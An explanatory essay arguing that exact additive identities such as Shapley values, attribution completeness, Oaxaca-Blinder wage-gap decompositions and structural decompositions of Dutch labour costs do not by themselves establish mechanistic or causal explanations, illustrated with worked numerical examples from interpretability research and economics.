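# Why an exact additive accounting identity does not validate a mechanistic explanation

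## What an exact sum says and what a mechanism claims

An additive identity is an equation, true by construction, that writes a total as a sum of parts. Economists use such equations to divide a country's growth among labour, capital and productivity, or to divide the wage gap between two groups of workers into a part that differences in their characteristics account for and a remainder. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI models produce their outputs, use them to divide an output among a model's inputs or internal components. The parts would add up exactly whatever had produced the total, so an exact sum does not show what produced it, though readers easily assume that it does. *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) similarly warns that the economic methods quantify contributions "in an accounting sense" but may not deepen understanding of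 the underlying mechanisms.

A shop raises the price of a product from 10 to 15, and sales fall from 100 units to 80. Revenue, which is price times quantity, rises from 1,000 to 1,200. How this gain of 200 divides between price and sales depends on which is assumed to change first. If the price changes first, the rise adds 5 × 100 = 500, and the fall in sales at the new price then takes away 15 × 20 = 300. If sales change first, the fall takes away 10 × 20 = 200 at the old price, and the price rise then adds 5 × 80 = 400.

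| Way of dividing the gain | Price | Quantity | Interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price changes first | +500 | −300 | none | +200 |
| Quantity changes first | +400 | −200 | none | +200 |
| Each change at the other's old value | +500 | −200 | −100 | +200 |
| Average of the two orders | +450 | −250 | none | +200 |

Each row is a decomposition, a way of dividing a total or a difference into parts that add up to it. All four rows use the same baseline, the point from which the difference is measured, which economists call the reference group or base period. The first two rows differ in their path, the order or route by which the factors move from their baseline values to their actual values. Two factors can change in two orders, and n factors in n! orders. The third row avoids choosing an order by putting the overlap of the two changes in its own column. Every row is consistent with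 the shop's books, so we cannot tell from them which row is right.

The owner may also want to know what revenue would have been without the price rise. If the higher price alone drove customers away, revenue would have stayed at 1,000, and the effect of the rise is +200. If a rival opened next door and sales would have dropped to 80 anyway, the old price would have brought in 800, and the effect is +400. The recorded prices and quantities are the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires an identification assumption, which neither the data nor the sum implies. Without one, no number can be read as a causal effect. Fortin and colleagues give an example from labour economics. Today's non-union wages are a doubtful guide to wages in a world without unions, because abolishing unions would probably change non-union wages too.

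### How much one equation leaves open

Many more exact divisions are possible than the four rows show. If n contributions must satisfy c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ = T, where T is the total, the first n − 1 can take any values, provided the last equals T minus their sum. For the shop, +1,000 for price and −800 for quantity is also exact, as is 0 for price and +200 for quantity.

A further rule narrows the choice. The best known comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 added three conditions to the requirement of an exact sum: interchangeable factors get equal shares, a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing, and shares combine linearly when games do. Only the average over every order meets all four conditions, and for the shop it is the last row of the table. Someone must still decide first what it means for a factor to be absent, and as Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local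 Additive Feature Attribution*, different decisions lead to different Shapley values.

A residual is the part of a total that the named factors do not account for. Entering it as its own term makes the sum exact, whatever the other terms are. If we credit 50 of the shop's gain to the price and 70 to a sunny spring, and enter the remaining 80 as "other", the equation holds. It would hold for any other list of factors too, so the equality is not informative, though the size of the residual may be.

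### Attributions and completeness

In machine learning, an attribution is the number a method assigns to one input or component as its share of an output. Write f for the model, x for the input and x′ for the baseline input, perhaps a blank image or an average case. An attribution method has the property of completeness if its attributions φ satisfy

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

Other names for this property include efficiency, local accuracy and summation-to-delta. It gives attributions a unit, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits it with grounding their magnitude and sign. An attribution of 0.3 represents 0.3 units of the difference between the output and its baseline value, so it has no meaning without a specified baseline.

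Sarpong and Commey show how much the baseline matters using the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, a product like revenue, at the point where both inputs equal 1. They apply Integrated Gradients, a method that accumulates the model's gradient along a straight line from baseline to input. From a baseline of (0, 0), it gives each input one half. From a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input nothing and the second the whole output of 1. Both answers are correct, because each explains the change in output from a different starting point.

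When factors interact, a factor's share of the total can differ from the effect of changing it. In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) discuss a linear model with coefficients βᵢ, which has no interactions. The attribution βᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is exactly how much the output changes when only input i moves from its baseline x′ᵢ to xᵢ, so the input's share equals the effect of changing it. They argue that users who interpret attributions for complex models in the same way will often be misled, because such models learn interactions among correlated inputs.

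### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Most current models are transformers, built as a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which runs through all the layers. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to the stream.

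*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes out these additions as a single sum. The residual stream after any layer equals the initial encoding of the tokens plus the output of every attention and MLP block so far. A final matrix turns the stream into logits. If we hold fixed a rescaling step called layer normalisation, each logit is also a sum of contributions, so the transformer has its own additive identity.

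But later terms in this sum depend on earlier ones. Each block computes its output from the stream that earlier blocks have written to, so changing an early head also changes later terms. A component's direct effect, which is what it adds straight to the output, can therefore differ from its total effect, which is how far the output moves when the component changes and everything downstream responds.

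Researchers look inside a model for features and circuits. A feature is a structure in the model's activity, often a direction in the space of possible activations, that corresponds to a concept such as "the colour red". A circuit is a subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, that together carry out some behaviour. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences. If A B C appeared earlier and A B appears again, the model predicts C. In a small two-layer transformer, an early "previous-token" head copies information about each token to the position after it, and a later "induction" head uses those copies to find what followed B last time.

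The previous-token head might add nothing directly to the logit for C, even though the prediction depends on it. A list of direct contributions would then assign the head zero and still sum exactly to the logit. Completeness in the sense of an exact sum therefore differs from circuit completeness, which requires a proposed circuit to include every component that takes part in the behaviour. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for something closer to circuit completeness, the share of a behaviour that the identified components account for.

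### What a mechanistic explanation adds

A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which internal parts produce a behaviour and how, and it implies what would happen if those parts were different. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires such explanations to be about the model itself, refer to real entities within it, and be causal and falsifiable. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), takes the causal requirement to mean a continuous chain of steps from cause to phenomenon, which correlations and general laws do not provide.

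Researchers test the implications of a mechanistic explanation by intervening. In an ablation, they replace a component's activity with a fixed, average or resampled value and see what changes. A complete set of attributions may not predict the result. For example, the functions x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁x₂ both equal 2 at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value each give every input an attribution of 1 for either function. But setting x₁ to zero lowers the first function to 1 and the second to 0, which reveals a difference in mechanism that the attributions don't show.

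### Three senses of faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it fits the model, but they use the word for several kinds of fit.

The least demanding standard is that the explanation and the model give the same outputs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. Different procedures can meet this standard. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting algorithms, which produce the same ordered list by different steps. Olah then took a neural network that computes absolute values and trained a transcoder, a simpler stand-in for a layer, to imitate it on data in which one particular input kept recurring. The transcoder developed a unit that recognised this input and produced the memorised answer, although the original network treats the input like any other. Olah presents the result as preliminary, but as a constructed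 counterexample it is enough to show that matching outputs can come from different computations.

Output matching can also mislead researchers when they choose between circuits. To score a circuit, they replace the signals from the rest of the model and compare the outputs with the intact model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared equally sized circuits from four discovery methods, using a standard score of this kind. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the better-scoring circuit reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts.

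In a stricter sense, an explanation is faithful if it predicts the effects of interventions. Below, "faithfulness" without a qualifier has this meaning. Barez and colleagues measure it by the correlation between a method's attributions and the changes that ablations cause and, where the attributions are meant to estimate those changes, also by the average error. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires agreement within a stated tolerance over a stated family of interventions. It also requires that training has prepared the model for the altered states, because otherwise a test may record how the model behaves in conditions it never learned to handle.

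Hancox-Li and Kumar describe a requirement that, for every subset of the inputs, the sum of the attributions should be proportional to the joint effect of resetting those inputs to the baseline. Completeness guarantees this only when all the inputs are reset at once, which is one of 1,023 possible resets if there are ten inputs.

The most demanding sense of faithfulness concerns the computation itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation's intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. Other researchers look to the weights, the learned numbers that define the model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which divides a network's weights into simple pieces, uses "faithfulness" only for an additive identity, the requirement that the pieces sum to the original weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq,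 Braun and colleagues, 2026) separates this requirement from faithfulness to the mechanism. It calls the pieces "parameter-faithful" if they sum to the weights, which a residual term ensures. It calls them "mechanistically faithful" if, on a given input, every set of pieces that includes the causally important ones is enough to compute the output. The condition covers every such set because two pieces may push the output in opposite directions. Removing both then changes nothing, although removing either one alone does, so a single test that removes them together would wrongly classify them as unimportant.

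### What an identity does guarantee

An exact sum is still useful, partly because it counts nothing twice. The effects of separate interventions can count the same thing twice. If the shop's price goes back to 10 while sales stay at 80, revenue drops by 400. If sales go back to 100 while the price stays at 15, revenue rises by 300. By this measure the price change is worth +400 and the sales change −300, for a total of +100, but revenue actually rose by 200. Each figure measures the effect of reversing one change, but the two together can't be used to divide the total.

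The sum also helps catch arithmetic errors. If a researcher leaves out a layer when adding up the contributions to a logit, the result will usually differ from the known total. If the residual is listed separately, readers can also see how much of the total the named factors don't account for. But a small residual is weaker evidence than it looks, because large errors of opposite sign can cancel within it.

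Whether these benefits justify requiring completeness is disputed. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) questioned the requirement early on, noting that game theory has two indices of power, only one of which is complete, and that the choice between them depends on how statistically independent the inputs are. Fortin and colleagues defend decompositions more modestly, as a guide to what to study next. For example, if differences in occupation account for a large part of the gender wage gap, that is a reason to study how men and women choose their occupations.

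## The gender wage gap: how the reference group changes the answer

Men earn more than women on average in most countries, and part of the gap is associated with differences in experience, schooling and occupation. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a method for estimating the size of that part. Their method, known as the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, is now a standard tool in labour economics, and health researchers use it to compare groups of patients. Its parts always add up exactly to the gap, but their sizes depend on which group's pay the analyst takes as the reference.

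### Two counterfactual wages

An analyst fits two linear regressions, one to men's data and one to women's. Each predicts wages from characteristics such as years of experience, and each characteristic's coefficient is the extra pay associated with one more unit of it. X stands for men's average characteristics and B for men's coefficients, while x and b stand for women's. The intercept counts as the coefficient of a characteristic that equals 1 for everyone. A regression with an intercept fits the average of its own data exactly, even if the true relationship is not a straight line. Men's average wage is therefore XB, women's is xb, and the gap is XB − xb.

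To split the gap, the analyst brings in a wage that nobody earns: xB, the average that women would earn if employers rewarded their characteristics at men's rates. Adding and subtracting it gives

XB − xb = (X − x)B + x(B − b).

The term (X − x)B is the explained part, or composition effect, which prices the differences in characteristics at men's rates. The term x(B − b) is the unexplained part, or wage structure effect, which covers the differences in the rates themselves. The analyst could equally have used Xb, the average that men would earn at women's rates:

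XB − xb = (X − x)b + X(B − b).

A threefold version measures both differences from women's values and gives their overlap its own interaction term:

XB − xb = (X − x)b + x(B − b) + (X − x)(B − b).

This is the shop's revenue again, with coefficients in place of prices and characteristics in place of quantities.

*Identifying and measuring economic discrimination*, published by IZA World of Labor, gives an example in which employers pay men $2 and women $1 for each year of education, and men average 14 years to women's 12. The wage gap is $28 − $12 = $16. Valued at men's rate, the two extra years of education account for $4 of the gap and leave $12 unexplained, while at women's rate they account for $2 and leave $14. A threefold decomposition attributes $2 to education, $12 to the difference in rates, and $2 to the interaction between the two.

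Fortin and colleagues use "reference group" for the group whose coefficients are used to value the characteristics. In this example, the guide uses the term for the other group, so anyone comparing studies needs to check which coefficients each one used.

### One gap of 0.233

Fortin and colleagues apply the method to about 5,300 American workers from the NLSY79, a long-running survey, who were aged 35 to 43 in 2000. The gap in log wages is 0.233, which means that men earned about 26% more than women. The table shows four ways to divide this gap.

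| Coefficients used | Explained | Unexplained | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | 0.197 | 0.036 | 85% |
| Women's | 0.136 | 0.097 | 58% |
| Weighted average of the two | 0.167 | 0.066 | 72% |
| Pooled regression | 0.142 | 0.092 | 61% |

The unexplained part is small enough to be statistical noise when men's coefficients are used, but it is clearly above zero with any of the other three sets. The interaction term in the threefold decomposition is 0.197 − 0.136 = 0.061.

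Most of that 0.061 comes from one characteristic, part-time work. The women had spent 13.5% of their working lives in part-time jobs and the men 4.9%. The wage penalty for part-time work is much larger in the men's regression (a coefficient of −0.749) than in the women's (−0.197), so the same difference in part-time work explains 0.064 log points at men's rates and 0.017 at women's. Few men had worked part-time for long, so the men's coefficient is based largely on a small and perhaps unusual group, yet it largely determines how much of the gap counts as explained.

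The two reference groups correspond to different questions. According to the fitted regressions, women would have earned 0.036 log points more on average at men's rates, and men would have earned 0.097 log points less at women's rates. Policy advice can depend on which figure an analyst reports. IZA World of Labor says the division at men's rates could be read as showing relatively little discrimination on average, so that public day care would do more to narrow the gap than intervention in the labour market, while the division at women's rates suggests more severe discrimination.

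Some economists prefer a pay schedule between men's and women's because they think pay without discrimination would lie there. They average the two sets of coefficients or estimate one set from a regression that pools men and women. If the pooled regression leaves out the worker's sex, its other coefficients absorb part of the gap and are biased. The last row of the table avoids this by including sex as a variable, whose coefficient is then the unexplained part of the gap. Both methods still assume that the resulting schedule resembles pay without discrimination. Fortin and colleagues treat the choice of reference as the choice of a meaningful counterfactual, and write that "there will be no right answer".

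### When the sign changes too

In the NLSY79 the explained part is positive whichever coefficients the analyst uses, so the choice affects only its size. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) asked whether the choice can also reverse the sign of the explained part. They used records of intensive-care patients. The outcome was death in hospital, and the characteristics were six measurements at admission, including age, heart rate and temperature.

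Among 816 patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women's coefficients, the explained part of this gap is 2.1 points and statistically significant, which suggests that men arrived in a worse state. With men's coefficients, it is −0.7 points, which suggests that men arrived in a slightly better state. Neither the negative value nor the whole gap is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the example is weak evidence that the data support opposite conclusions, but it shows how easily an analyst who used only one reference group could reach a firm conclusion.

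The result reverses because the coefficients differ between the sexes. The men were nearly four years older on average. In the women's regression, age is associated with a higher risk of death, so the age difference alone adds about 0.015 to the explained part. In the men's regression, age makes no difference. The men also had higher temperatures, which are associated with slightly higher risk for women and lower risk for men.

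A reversal can happen without any sampling error. Quintero and colleagues construct two populations in which blood pressure depends on body mass index (BMI) along known straight lines:

| | Average BMI | Intercept | Slope | Average blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group H | 25 | 110.4 | 1.0 | 135.4 |
| Group K | 27 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 137.8 |

The gap is −2.4. With H's slope, the difference in BMI explains −2.0 and leaves −0.4 unexplained. With K's slope, it explains −2.8 and leaves +0.4. If the unexplained part stands for the quality of care, then H's care lowers blood pressure in the first calculation and raises it in the second. More data could not show which calculation is right, because the example already uses the true values.

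To see how often this happens, they divided the intensive-care patients into 139 overlapping subsets and repeated the analysis with five kinds of model. With linear regression, the explained or unexplained part changed sign in 27 subsets. With TabPFN, a large pretrained transformer for tabular data, it changed in 76. Far fewer of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level (2 for linear regression and 19 for TabPFN), even though the test required only one of the two estimates to differ from zero. A hundred of the subsets were random draws from the same patients, so these counts don't show how often reversals would occur in other data. Flexible models did not always do worse. In US census data on incomes, the sign changed in 35 of 217 comparisons with linear regression and in 29 with boosted decision trees.

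Quintero and colleagues also calculated what share of all possible coefficients would produce a reversal. They rescaled the characteristics so that every average is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, which makes the explained part the sum of the reference group's coefficients. If all coefficients within a range symmetric around zero are equally likely, each group's sum is positive half the time, independently of the other's, so the two sums have opposite signs exactly half the time. For the unexplained part, the share of reversals approaches one half as the number of characteristics grows.

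Actual coefficients are not spread evenly in this way. A condition that raises men's risk of death seldom lowers women's, so the two sums usually have the same sign. With linear regression, the explained part reversed sign in only 11 of the 139 subsets. The unexplained part keeps its sign whenever the group with the higher intercept also gains more from its characteristics. That condition held in 182 of 400 census comparisons but in none of the hospital subsets. The volume result shows that reversals can occur without specially chosen coefficients, but it is weak evidence of how common they are in practice.

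They advise always reporting both directions. Averaging them, as the Shapley value would, hides the disagreement, because an average near zero can come from two small effects or from two large ones of opposite sign.

### Dividing the parts by characteristic

The explained and unexplained parts are each a sum over characteristics, so an analyst can calculate how much schooling, experience or industry contributes to either one. In the NLSY79, work experience contributes 0.137 of the 0.197 explained part when men's coefficients are used. The unexplained part is harder to divide, because many characteristics have no natural zero.

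Fortin and colleagues use industry to demonstrate the problem, sorting workers into four sectors. Every worker belongs to exactly one sector, so the four sector indicators always add to 1 and duplicate the intercept. The analyst therefore has to omit one sector, and the coefficients of the other three measure pay relative to it. Changing the omitted sector leaves every predicted wage the same but shifts an amount between the intercept and the sector coefficients. Because that amount differs between men and women, the shift changes how the decomposition splits the unexplained part of the gap between industry and the intercept.

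| Omitted sector | Returns to industry | Intercept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, construction, transport and utilities | −0.092 | +0.128 | +0.036 |
| Manufacturing | +0.014 | +0.022 | +0.036 |
| Education, health and public administration | +0.032 | +0.004 | +0.036 |
| Other services | −0.012 | +0.048 | +0.036 |

The other characteristics contribute almost nothing, so industry and the intercept make up the whole unexplained part. Fortin and colleagues report −0.092 and +0.014. They label +0.014 as the result of omitting education and health, but their coefficients give this value when manufacturing is the omitted sector. The last two rows follow from the same coefficients. An analyst who omits the primary sector would report that differences in the returns to industry narrow the wage gap significantly, while one who omits manufacturing would find no clear effect.

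The problem is milder in the explained part of the gap. With men's coefficients, industry as a whole contributes 0.017 whichever sector the analyst omits, but manufacturing alone contributes 0.004 if the omitted sector is the primary sector and 0.011 if it is education and health. Test scores raise the same problem as sectors in the unexplained part, because adding 100 points to everyone's score would move some of the unexplained gap from the score to the intercept or back.

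Frank Jones objected in 1983 that dividing the unexplained part in this way is mostly "arbitrary and uninterpretable". Oaxaca and Michael Ransom, Javier Gardeazabal and Arantza Ugidos, and Myeong-Su Yun later worked on normalisations, rules that remove the dependence on the omitted category. One rule makes the categories' coefficients sum to zero, so that each measures a departure from their simple average. Another weights the categories by their size. On the NLSY79 coefficients, industry's contribution would be about −0.014 with the simple average and about −0.007 with weighting by size. The result now depends on the choice of rule instead of the choice of omitted sector, and Yun concedes that some arbitrariness is unavoidable.

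Fortin and colleagues call invariance "elusive" and argue that analysts should not pursue it at the expense of meaning. A normalised coefficient depends on the sample, which makes studies hard to compare. High-school graduates, by contrast, are a recognisable group, and many studies measure the returns to education against them. Fortin and colleagues advise analysts to choose an omitted group that makes economic sense and to state the comparison it implies.

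Another approach uses the intercept values in the table as estimates of the unexplained gap within each sector, such as 0.128 in the primary sector and 0.022 in manufacturing. These estimates do not depend on which sector the regression omits, but they add up to 0.202, not the total of 0.036. Fortin and colleagues recover the total by weighting each sector's gap by the share of women who work there. With these weights, other services account for 58% of the unexplained part and the primary sector for 31%.

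The order in which an analyst adds characteristics can also change the result. A single regression with all of them has no order, but Jonah Gelbach pointed out that order matters in a series of decompositions, each with a few more characteristics than the last. When two characteristics are correlated, the series attributes the part of the gap they both explain to whichever is added first. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (Jackson and VanderWeele, 2017) revisits an analysis of the wage gap between Black and white men in the same American survey, in which controlling for test scores alone removed 72% of the gap. In the paper's own estimates, controlling for family circumstances in childhood removes 26%, and adding test scores brings the total to 74%. Test scores therefore account for almost three quarters of the gap if they are added first and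 about half if they are added second.

More flexible models bring a related problem. Machine-learning researchers have several ways to split a curved prediction function into one term per variable, and these terms can be used in place of regression coefficients. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) shows that two popular methods can find differences in pay rates where there are none. One of them, functional ANOVA, splits a function into a constant, a term for each variable and interaction terms, with each term centred to average zero over the population. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ in both populations, but x₁ averages 0 in one and μ in the other. The term for x₁ is then x₁ in the first population and x₁ − μ in the second. Comparing the two terms suggests a difference of −μ in how the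 populations reward x₁, although they reward it identically. The constants differ by +μ, so the total is still correct, just as the intercept offset the changes in the industry figure.

Accumulated local effects, the other method, builds each variable's term from the function's average slope in that variable. If the outcome is x₁x₂ in both populations, the slope in x₁ is x₂, so the average slope depends on the average of x₂. The method therefore shows a difference between the populations in the effect of x₁ on the outcome, even when they differ only in their values of x₂.

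Quintero and colleagues prove that, for discrete variables and under smoothness conditions, a method must ignore how the characteristics are distributed to avoid this error in every case. They conjecture the same for continuous variables. Functional ANOVA meets this condition if it weights all values equally, but it then relies on the model's predictions for combinations of characteristics that may not appear in the data.

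### From a component to a cause

A causal reading is still possible. Fortin and colleagues give three identification assumptions under which the unexplained part of the wage gap reflects only differences in how employers pay men and women.

The central assumption is ignorability. Among men and women with the same recorded characteristics, unrecorded characteristics such as ability must have the same distribution. Ability may be related to schooling, as long as it is related in the same way for men and women. The regression would then misstate the return to schooling, but the division of the gap into explained and unexplained parts would remain valid. Ignorability fails if working women differ from working men in ways the data do not record. If only the most able women look for work because the rest expect discrimination, the unexplained part will be too small.

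Overlapping support requires that every combination of characteristics found in one group also occurs in the other. An immigrant's age at arrival, for example, has no equivalent among native workers, so native wages can't be used to estimate its effect on pay. The remaining assumption is that the other group's observed pay schedule would apply in the imagined situation. Dividing the two parts further by characteristic requires stronger assumptions, such as that the true wage equation is linear.

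Even where all three assumptions hold, Fortin and colleagues doubt that the unexplained part of a gender gap is a causal effect. Nobody can assign a worker's sex like an experimental treatment, and many of the characteristics are consequences of being a man or a woman in a given labour market. If employers' treatment of women leads some of them into part-time work, the resulting loss of pay appears in the explained part. Holding such characteristics fixed leaves a direct effect and excludes the indirect effects that run through them. An unexplained part of 0.036 is therefore compatible with a good deal of discrimination.

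One way forward is to ask about changing a characteristic instead of the group. Jackson and VanderWeele consider how several interventions would change the wage gap between Black and white men, which is initially 0.41 log points. Giving Black men the same distribution of childhood circumstances as white men would reduce the gap by 26%. Giving them the same distribution of test scores, without changing childhood circumstances, would reduce it by 66%. Doing both would reduce it by 74%. The two separate reductions add up to 92%, more than the reduction from doing both, because better childhood circumstances work partly by raising test scores and both figures include that route. Each percentage has a causal meaning if the data record everything that affects both the characteristic and wages, but the percentages do not form a decomposition of the gap.

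Didden's *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* separates three questions that a component of a pay gap might answer: through which routes a person's sex affects pay, how far a change in working conditions would shrink the gap that sex causes, and how far it would shrink the observed gap. The first question requires the strongest assumptions, while the third requires only that no unrecorded factor affects both working conditions and pay. Didden answers the third with 2017 survey data from western Germany and finds that the gap in log hourly wages could fall by up to 86% if women and men had the same distribution of ten characteristics. Full-time employment and work experience matter most. The estimate does not specify a policy that would bring about this change.

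A larger change could also alter the pay schedules. Economists use the term "partial equilibrium" for an analysis that ignores this effect. If ignorability holds, current non-union wages are a reasonable guide to what one union member would earn in a non-union job. H. Gregg Lewis pointed out in the 1960s that they are a poor guide to what workers would earn in a country without unions. The same limit applies to the gender gap, since paying all women at men's current rates might change what employers pay men.

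Fortin and colleagues apply their warning about mechanisms to estimates of causal effects as well as decompositions. In a Canadian experiment, researchers offered a generous work subsidy to randomly chosen people. Random selection made those who got the offer similar to those who didn't, so the difference between the groups measured the offer's effect without the problems above. David Card and Dean Hyslop still had to model how people search for jobs to explain why the offer reduced reliance on social assistance.

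Fortin and colleagues likewise recommend that wage researchers follow a decomposition with a model of the behaviour behind its main factors and test that model against data. Such models have their own assumptions. Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin used one to attribute 90% of the variation in young men's lifetime welfare to differences already present at age 16. In a later model, which allowed for the difficulty of finding jobs and for unexpected job loss, these early differences mattered considerably less.

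## Dutch labour costs: twenty-four exact answers to one question

An analyst who divides a wage gap between characteristics and pay rates can take the two changes in either order. The number of possible orders grows quickly with more factors. Economists who study how a country's industries change often use four or more, but for years they paid little attention to how much the order affected their results. Dietzenbacher and Los (1998), in *Structural Decomposition Techniques*, measured the effect by decomposing the growth of Dutch labour costs in every possible order.

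### From two orders to n!

Suppose that y is a product of three factors, x₁x₂x₃, and that all three change between year 0 and year 1. The analyst can replace the old values with the new ones, one factor at a time, and record how far y moves at each step. Starting with x₁ gives

Δy = Δx₁·x₂(0)·x₃(0) + x₁(1)·Δx₂·x₃(0) + x₁(1)·x₂(1)·Δx₃.

Starting from the other end gives

Δy = Δx₁·x₂(1)·x₃(1) + x₁(0)·Δx₂·x₃(1) + x₁(0)·x₂(0)·Δx₃.

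Dietzenbacher and Los call these the polar forms. In each term, the factors already changed have their new values and the rest have their old ones. Each step from the old y to the new y starts where the last one ended, so the terms always add up exactly. But the numbering of the factors is arbitrary, and every renumbering gives another exact decomposition. There are n! ways to number n factors, so three factors have 6 decompositions and four have 24. Dietzenbacher and Los see no theoretical reason to prefer any one of them.

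### Bars and restaurants

The Dutch study used input-output tables, which record what each sector of an economy buys from the others, for 214 sectors in 1986 and 1992. Dietzenbacher and Los wrote each sector's labour costs as a product of four factors:

- the labour cost per unit of the sector's output
- technology, meaning how much each sector must produce, directly and for other sectors, to meet one unit of final demand
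- the mix of final demand, meaning how buyers such as households, government and foreign customers spread their spending over products
- the level of final demand, meaning how much each group of buyers spends in total.

The tables are in current prices, so the technology factor also picks up changes in relative prices.

In bars and restaurants, labour costs rose from 189 to 416 million guilders, an increase of 227 million. The table shows how much of this increase, in millions of guilders, each factor accounts for across the 24 orders.

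| Factor | Lowest | Highest | Mean of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour cost per unit | 16.1 | 32.6 | 23.9 |
| Technology | 19.0 | 27.4 | 23.1 |
| Mix of final demand | 83.1 | 120.3 | 101.3 |
| Level of final demand | 59.3 | 99.3 | 78.8 |

The mix and level of spending interact. A shift in spending towards bars adds more to their labour costs if total spending has already grown, and growth in total spending adds more if bars already receive a larger share of it. A decomposition therefore attributes more of the increase to whichever of the two it changes later. In one of the 24 decompositions, the mix accounts for 53% of the increase and the level for 26%. In another, the mix accounts for 37% and the level for 44%. An economist could conclude from the same tables either that the Dutch had come to prefer eating out or that they had more money to spend.

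Bars and restaurants are not unusual. Across all sectors, the gap between a factor's highest and lowest contributions to labour costs averaged 31% of its mean contribution for the level of demand, 43% for labour cost per unit, 55% for technology and 60% for the mix. Merging the 214 sectors into 27 before the calculation reduced these figures only to between 24% and 50%. In the ten sectors that Dietzenbacher and Los present in detail, no contribution changes sign, unlike the explained part of the gap for some hospital patients.

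The order matters less when the factors change little. With two factors, the two orders differ by exactly Δx₁ × Δx₂, which for the shop's price and sales is 5 × 20 = 100. If both changes were a tenth as large, the difference would be a hundredth as large. *Energy decomposition analysis* (De Boer, 2008) gives an example from Korea in which the order hardly matters. Apart from the growth of the economy, three factors changed the carbon dioxide emissions of seven industries. Lower emissions per unit of output reduced the total by 24.2% in one order and 25.3% in another, and the other four orders gave figures in between.

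### Four remedies

Many researchers report the mean of the two polar forms. This mean is exact, and swapping the two years changes only its sign. It gives one order and its reverse a weight of one half each, and the other orders no weight. With four factors there are 12 such pairs, and which pair counts as polar depends on how the analyst lists the factors. In the Dutch data, this arbitrary choice made little difference to the averages. For labour costs, the polar mean was typically within half a percent of the mean of all 24 orders. But the polar forms were a poor guide to the spread. For technology, the gap between them was less than half of the full range in 54% of sectors.

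Another remedy multiplies each factor's change by the midpoint between the old and new values of every other factor. With two factors, this is exact and equivalent to averaging the two orders. With three, it leaves a residual of ¼Δx₁Δx₂Δx₃. In the Dutch data, the residual averaged only 0.75% of the change in a sector's labour costs. Dietzenbacher and Los warn that this method may look like a solution but "only conceals the problem". The nearly exact sum does not show that the 24 exact decompositions disagree with one another.

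The mean over all orders is the Shapley value. Let N be the set of all n factors, and let v(S) be the value of y when the factors in a set S have their new values and all others have their old ones. Factor i then receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of factors that excludes i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The second bracket is what changing factor i adds once the factors in S have changed. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly those factors change before i. With four factors, as de Boer shows, the weight is 1/4 if i changes first, 1/4 if it changes last, and 1/12 for each of the six sets in between. De Boer also points out that Siegel had derived the equivalent average for index numbers in 1945, eight years before Shapley's paper.

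Shapley proposed a rule for dividing joint earnings among players who cooperate. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, applied it to inequality. Factors replace the players, and a measure of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, replaces the earnings. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend the rule for economic models in which many factors interact. They illustrate it with the function β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₂X₃. The rule assigns β₁X₁ to X₁ and β₂X₂ to X₂, and splits the interaction β₃X₂X₃ equally between X₂ and X₃. The constant β₀ belongs to the baseline, so no factor receives it.

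Logarithms avoid orders altogether. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so a proportional change in a single product divides naturally among them. The shop's price changed by a factor of 1.5, its sales by a factor of 0.8 and its revenue by a factor of 1.2, and ln 1.5 + ln 0.8 = ln 1.2. To convert these logarithms into money, the analyst multiplies each by the logarithmic mean of the old and new revenue, (1,200 − 1,000) / ln 1.2, or about 1,097. The price then contributes +445 and sales −245, close to the Shapley values of +450 and −250.

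When a total is a sum of products, as labour costs are, the Montgomery method divides each product in this way and adds up the results. De Boer (2006), in *Structural decomposition analysis and index number theory*, applied it to the Dutch tables. For bars and restaurants, one version attributes 104.1 million guilders to the mix and 76.6 million to the level, near the means of the 24 orders. The results differ much more for wholesale and retail trade, where the treatment of trade margins matters. The method also has trouble with values that are zero or change sign, because the logarithms it needs do not exist. De Boer suggests replacing zeros with tiny positive numbers. Changes in stocks were often negative in one year and positive in the other, so he spread them over the other entries in the table.

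### The path between two dates

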